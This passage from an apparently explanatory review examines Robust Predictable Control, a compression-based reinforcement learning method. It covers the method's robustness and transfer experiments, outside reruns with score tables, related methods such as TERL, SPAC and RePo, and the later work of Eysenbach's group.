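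None of the tests compares RPC with a method built for robustness, and the one by Tessler and colleagues would have been an obvious choice. That method beat its baseline on most of their tasks even without disturbances, whereas compression often lowers reward on the training task. Eysenbach and colleagues present compression as a simple way to get "a modicum of robustness" and say they don't claim it is the best method. All the tests with adversaries and altered physics use one robot, Ant, so they show little about how far the benefit extends to other robots.

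### Reusing a representation on new tasks

When RPC runs open-loop, a single starting representation stands for a whole sequence of actions. If the agent has learned useful sequences on one task, it might solve another by finding the right starting representation.

To test this, the authors trained RPC to push an object to a goal with a robot arm in the simulated benchmark Meta-World. The positions of the object and the goal varied, so they expected different representations to stand for different movements. They cut the representation from 50 numbers to three to make it easier to search. For each new task, they reused the trained networks and searched for one or two starting representations that earned a high reward, using an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. The new tasks included pressing a button (one representation lasting 100 steps), opening a drawer (two lasting 75 steps each) and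 the hardest, pushing an object past a wall (two lasting 100 steps each).

They compared this with three alternatives: repeating a single action throughout, running the same search with untrained RPC networks, and training SAC from scratch. On the original pushing task, which served as a check, the search quickly found a single representation that worked. RPC then learned all three new tasks much faster than the alternatives, although SAC eventually overtook it on the wall task.

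The comparison with untrained networks is the most informative. Both searches covered equally few numbers, and RPC did better, so it had learned something useful from the pushing task. The comparison with SAC can't show this, because searching over three or six numbers is much easier than training a policy, and that alone might explain RPC's early lead. The authors didn't run the same search with representations from a VIB agent or another pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show that compression in particular was responsible.

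RPC also carries out these sequences without new observations, which is a demanding test of the predicted prior. The lack of observations may partly explain why SAC, which can react to what happens, does better in the end on the wall task.

### What counts as generalization and predictability

The claim that RPC generalizes well rests on the experiments with altered physics and with reused representations. Other researchers often use "generalization" to mean performance on unseen levels. Igl and colleagues, for example, tested their bottleneck on CoinRun, a platform game for measuring generalization. According to Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the game draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each new level. The difficulty influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. An agent can train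 on one set of levels and then face layouts it has never seen.

Eysenbach and colleagues ran no test of that kind, though it would have fit naturally with Lemma 5.1, which concerns new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. A heavier Ant is a different problem because no such robot was in the training distribution, so the experiments don't make up for the flaw in the lemma. They also include no physical robots, where delays, wear and sensor noise would occur together.

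RPC's model predicts the agent's own representations well enough for the agent to act for a while without observations. The authors didn't test whether people or a separate model could predict what a compressed agent would do next.

### The limitations they acknowledge

The main limitation Eysenbach and colleagues name is that policies using few bits will often earn less reward on the tasks they trained on. They think this is "likely irreconcilable" with the method. Some observations contain information that helps an agent earn reward, and an agent with too few bits to use it will do worse.

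They also see a conflict between RPC and exploration. An agent that is still learning may learn most from the states it finds hardest to predict, but RPC penalizes it for visiting them. They suggest that an agent could seek out as much information as possible while it explores and limit the information it uses only when it optimizes its policy. They didn't test this or study how compression affects exploration or the amount of experience needed for training.

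## How later researchers tested and received the idea

### A rerun on six locomotion tasks

The most direct outside test of RPC comes from You and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for a rival method of their own. They trained agents on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and a sixth, H1 Walk, that simulates a commercial humanoid robot. They ran the original RPC code and also rewrote RPC on top of the SAC code that their other agents used. The rewritten version gives the fairer comparison with SAC, since the two share everything except the method. These are the average scores over 20 seeds, with 90% confidence intervals:

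| Task | SAC | RPC, rewritten | RPC, original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 85 ± 17 | 26 ± 5 | 34 ± 12 |
| Hopper Stand | 683 ± 114 | 568 ± 96 | 476 ± 101 |
| Walker Walk | 962 ± 7 | 940 ± 21 | 951 ± 2 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 ± 36 | 772 ± 57 | 636 ± 10 |
| Humanoid Walk | 317 ± 93 | 53 ± 48 | 2 ± 1 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 ± 93 | 842 ± 77 | 598 ± 108 |

The rewritten RPC scored below SAC on five of the six tasks, and the original code scored below SAC on all six. The rewritten version's confidence intervals overlap with SAC's on four tasks, including Quadruped Walk, where RPC scored higher. The shortfall is clear only for the two humanoids, which have the most joints to control, with 19 and 21 action dimensions. Large observations don't seem to be the problem, because Quadruped Walk has the largest, at 78 numbers.

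You and colleagues don't report the bitrate they allowed RPC, which makes these scores hard to interpret. A low bitrate should reduce reward, as Eysenbach and colleagues expected, and a higher one might have improved the scores on the humanoid tasks. They also trained for one million steps, a third as many as in the original compression test. The software matters too, since the two versions of RPC differ by 244 points on Quadruped Walk, more than twice the gap between the rewritten version and SAC.

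### Share kept and reward earned

You and colleagues then disturbed the trained agents by changing the robots' body mass or adding random noise to their actions or observations. They label the resulting percentages as performance "drops", but each is the share of its undisturbed reward that an agent kept. They also plot scores normalized by dividing by the best method's result on each task. The scores in the table below are calculated from their undisturbed results and these percentages, and they match the values quoted in the paper for RPC and SAC under noise.

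| Disturbance | Share kept, RPC | Share kept, SAC | Score, RPC | Score, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Body mass × 1.5 | 78.7% | 73.2% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Action noise 0.30 | 90.7% | 89.1% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Observation noise 0.04 | 91.9% | 90.7% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Observation noise 0.10 | 79.9% | 77.7% | 0.50 | 0.62 |

RPC kept a larger share of its undisturbed reward than SAC at all 15 disturbance levels the researchers tried. At the strongest action and observation noise, it kept the largest share of any method, including the researchers' own. But SAC still earned more reward at every level, because it started well ahead and lost too little for RPC to catch up. Someone choosing a controller for these robots would therefore pick SAC over this version of RPC, but the share kept is the better measure of whether compression makes a policy less sensitive to disturbance.

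On that question the results slightly favor RPC. Its advantage is 5.5 percentage points with heavier bodies and about two with the strongest noise, but the percentages have no margins of error. A policy can also keep a large share of its score because the score was low to begin with, since noise does not lower the score of a robot that has already fallen. The two humanoid tasks make up about 27% of SAC's normalized total but only 8% of RPC's. If disturbances affect humanoids more than other robots, SAC's percentage would be lower for that reason alone. Percentages for each task would settle this, but the published ones are averages over all six.

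### Regular actions instead of few bits

You and colleagues object to RPC's basic approach. They argue that a policy performs poorly when it has to choose actions from little information about the state. Their alternative, Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning (TERL), leaves the policy free to use as much information as it likes and rewards it for acting in a regular way:

r* = r(sₜ, aₜ) + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁)

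Here q is a network that predicts the action from the previous action and the representations just before and after it. If the policy responds similarly to similar situations, q learns the pattern and the penalty stays small, no matter how many details of the observation the policy uses.

TERL had the highest average score on all six tasks, including 479 on Humanoid Walk. Setting α to zero turns TERL back into SAC, so a mild preference for regular behavior seems to have helped learning on these tasks. You et al. still expect this preference to hurt performance in tasks that call for unpredictable behavior, such as poker.

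TERL's measure of predictability has a weakness. Because q receives the representation that follows the action, it can sometimes infer the action from its effect, which a person trying to anticipate a robot cannot do.

You and colleagues also recorded the agents' states and actions, rounded them to one decimal place and compressed the files with bzip2, a file compressor that shrinks repetitive data most. TERL produced the smallest files. On Walker Walk, they judged by eye that RPC's gait had no clear repeating pattern, although SAC's was the most erratic. These tests come closer than anything in the original paper to checking whether RPC's behavior looks predictable to an observer, but a repeating gait is only one kind of predictability.

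### An earlier variant that compresses actions

TERL builds on work by Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, who call their approach "in some sense" a variant of RPC. They compress the sequence of actions instead of the sequence of observations, using the modified reward

r̃ = r(sₜ, aₜ) − α ( log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log p(aₜ | earlier actions) )

This has the same form as RPC's reward, with the policy in place of the encoder and a predictor of actions in place of the predicted prior. SAC is again the special case with a uniform predictor, and Saanum and colleagues tried two better predictors. Their SPAC agent learns a transformer network that takes the agent's recent actions as input. Their LZ-SAC agent uses LZ4, a standard file compressor, and penalizes each action according to how much it lengthens the compressed record of actions.

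The researchers tested LZ-SAC and SPAC on eight tasks with five seeds each. In the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks, SPAC earned only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return. It moved economically, holding some joints at a constant value and switching others between two extremes. One of its walkers pushed itself along mostly with its left leg.

Saanum and colleagues also divided each agent's return by the information in its actions, which they estimated from how varied the actions were over 50 episodes. SPAC had the highest return per bit on five of the eight tasks, and LZ-SAC on the other three. They consider SPAC's lower return and higher return per bit consistent with what Eysenbach and colleagues had found for a learned prior. They didn't run RPC, so their result is similar to the earlier finding but doesn't replicate it. Like the share of reward kept, return per bit can be high even when an agent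 does the task badly.

The same split appeared when they added noise to observations. SPAC lost a smaller percentage of its return than LZ-SAC or SAC, but LZ-SAC earned the most reward at every noise level. At the highest levels, SPAC's smaller losses only brought it about level with SAC.

Another of their experiments bears on how well RPC copes with missing observations. They let each agent act normally for 15 actions, then had its action predictor generate the rest of the episode without any further observations. The transformer, which was trained on successful behavior, generally did best. But LZ4, which had no training on robot behavior, came close to it on cheetah and walker running tasks by favoring actions that continued the existing pattern. These tasks are therefore relatively easy to perform without observations, and RPC's advantage on HalfCheetah and Walker may not carry over to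 less rhythmic tasks. RPC's success at pressing buttons and opening drawers without new observations is better evidence of how it handles such tasks.

Saanum and colleagues' results are also a reason to be cautious about You and colleagues' rerun. In the 2023 experiments by Saanum and colleagues, LZ-SAC learned at least as well as SAC on every task. When You and colleagues ran LZ-SAC, it scored below SAC on all six of their tasks, including three that both papers used (Cheetah Run, Hopper Stand and Quadruped Walk). A method can evidently look much worse when another team runs it with different settings, and this may have happened to RPC too.

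### Predictability to others

RPC trains an agent to be predictable to its own model. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, start from the people and machines around the agent. They point out that if others can't forecast a robot's movements, coordination suffers and unsafe situations may follow. They credit Eysenbach and colleagues with making the explicit connection between information penalties and predictable behavior, but they penalize unpredictability directly:

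maximize E( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) − k · h

The entropy rate h is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the states so far, and k sets how much predictability matters. An agent that always follows the same path has the lowest possible entropy rate.

Unlike RPC's objective, this one penalizes an agent for choosing actions at random. However, an agent can't easily learn from the entropy rate because the penalty for each state depends on the whole policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. This substitute has the same weakness as RPC's predicted prior, because in an environment without randomness it is zero for every policy, even a random one. To address this, they prove that if a policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and it minimizes the substitute, it also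 minimizes the true entropy rate. The proof doesn't cover policies that keep some randomness, as SAC's and RPC's do during training.

In a simulated highway task, their agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, much as RPC's compressed policies had. At the strongest setting, they drove about 10% slower than agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and their episodes lasted about 21% longer. They earned less reward per step but slightly more in total. Two quite different penalties produced similar driving, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of RPC.

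In a roundabout, though, the agents learned to keep up a high, constant speed, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity and driving fast got them through it sooner. A penalty on unpredictability encourages an agent to spend little time in complicated situations, which it can do either by hurrying through them or by hanging back. RPC's penalty could in principle have the same effect, so the cautious driving that Eysenbach and colleagues observed may be partly due to the roads they chose.

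Jarne Ornia and colleagues define predictability by how easily standard algorithms can forecast the agent's next state. They don't claim that every agent should be predictable, and their definition doesn't cover whether people also find predictable agents easier to anticipate.

### Ignoring distractions on a real robot

Eysenbach and his colleagues tested RPC only in simulation, but a closely related method, *RePo*, has run on a physical robot. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) designed it to help robots that learn from camera images ignore irrelevant movement in the background. They don't cite RPC, but they arrived at nearly the same measure of information. RePo trains a representation to predict reward while keeping it close to a predicted prior like RPC's. A television in the background is hard to predict and irrelevant to reward, so the representation uses less information by leaving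 it out.

RePo differs from RPC mainly in leaving the information penalty out of the policy's reward. The agent still learns to take in less information from its observations, but it isn't rewarded for steering toward predictable situations. RePo is therefore close to the comparison missing from the RPC paper, which would combine a predicted prior with an ordinary reward.

Zhu and colleagues had a wheeled robot find its way around a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of training, the robot reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts with RePo and in none with Dreamer, a leading method that learns by reconstructing the whole image. RePo also beat six other methods on six simulated tasks with videos in the background. A separate network trained to rebuild the images from RePo's representations could recover the robot but little of the background. These results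 suggest that a predicted prior can help by itself, at least when most of what the agent sees is irrelevant.

They also found that an agent that had learned to ignore the backgrounds in its training could still fail with new ones, because the first stage of its vision network had never processed such images. The agent recovered most of its performance after up to 50,000 further steps of adapting that stage, using ten matched pairs of recordings from the old and new settings. RPC's robustness argument has the same weakness, since a learned encoder ignores only what it has learned to recognize as irrelevant.

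### What Eysenbach's group did next

In later work, Eysenbach and his co-authors developed RPC's idea of a single objective for model and policy more than its limit on bits. In October 2021, a month after the RPC preprint, *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposed another such objective. This objective lowers the policy's reward for transitions that look unrealistic, so the agent avoids states where its model is wrong.

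In a small grid world, the agent needed this penalty. The researchers gave the agent a coarse model that treated each block of nine squares alike, which blurred the walls, and without the penalty the agent tried to walk through a wall. But with simulated robots the penalty made performance worse, so the researchers dropped it from the policy's reward. They explain that it is the exact opposite of a bonus for exploring where the model is still inaccurate. "Robust Predictable Control" raised the same conflict but did not test it. Its penalty is different because it applies to all unpredicted information, not only to a model's mistakes, but the result makes the concern more serious.

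A year later, in *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022), Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, including Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, reused RPC's encoder, predicted prior and high-level policy to learn from less experience. Their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), sets no bit budget. Its encoder penalty compares the same two distributions as RPC's information cost but averages over the model's predictions instead of the encoder's outputs. The penalty therefore measures how closely the model and encoder agree and no longer counts the bits the agent takes from its observations.

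After 200,000 steps, ALM outperformed earlier methods on four of five locomotion tasks. On a simplified humanoid, it scored 5,306, against 1,470 for SAC. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with You and colleagues' results, but ALM's score shows that an agent can learn to predict its own representations and still control a humanoid. This makes RPC's information limit a more likely cause of its trouble with the humanoid, though differences in tuning could also explain it.

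Ghugare and colleagues removed parts of ALM to see which ones mattered. Removing the encoder penalty hurt performance badly. The policy's own penalty for visiting poorly predicted states made learning more stable, especially for Ant and Walker, whereas the similar term in *Mismatched No More* had done harm. Ghugare and colleagues gave their penalty a tenth of the weight that their theory called for. Whether steering the agent toward predictable states helps or hinders learning may depend on how heavily the penalty is weighted.

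ALM also has a theorem much like RPC's Lemma 5.2. Like RPC's experiments, ALM's use ordinary rewards where the theory uses their logarithms. Ghugare and colleagues state that the objective they used in practice "is not guaranteed to be a lower bound."

In September 2024, Eysenbach still listed RPC among the selected publications on his homepage. By then he described his main interest as self-supervised reinforcement learning, in which agents learn without labels or human supervision.
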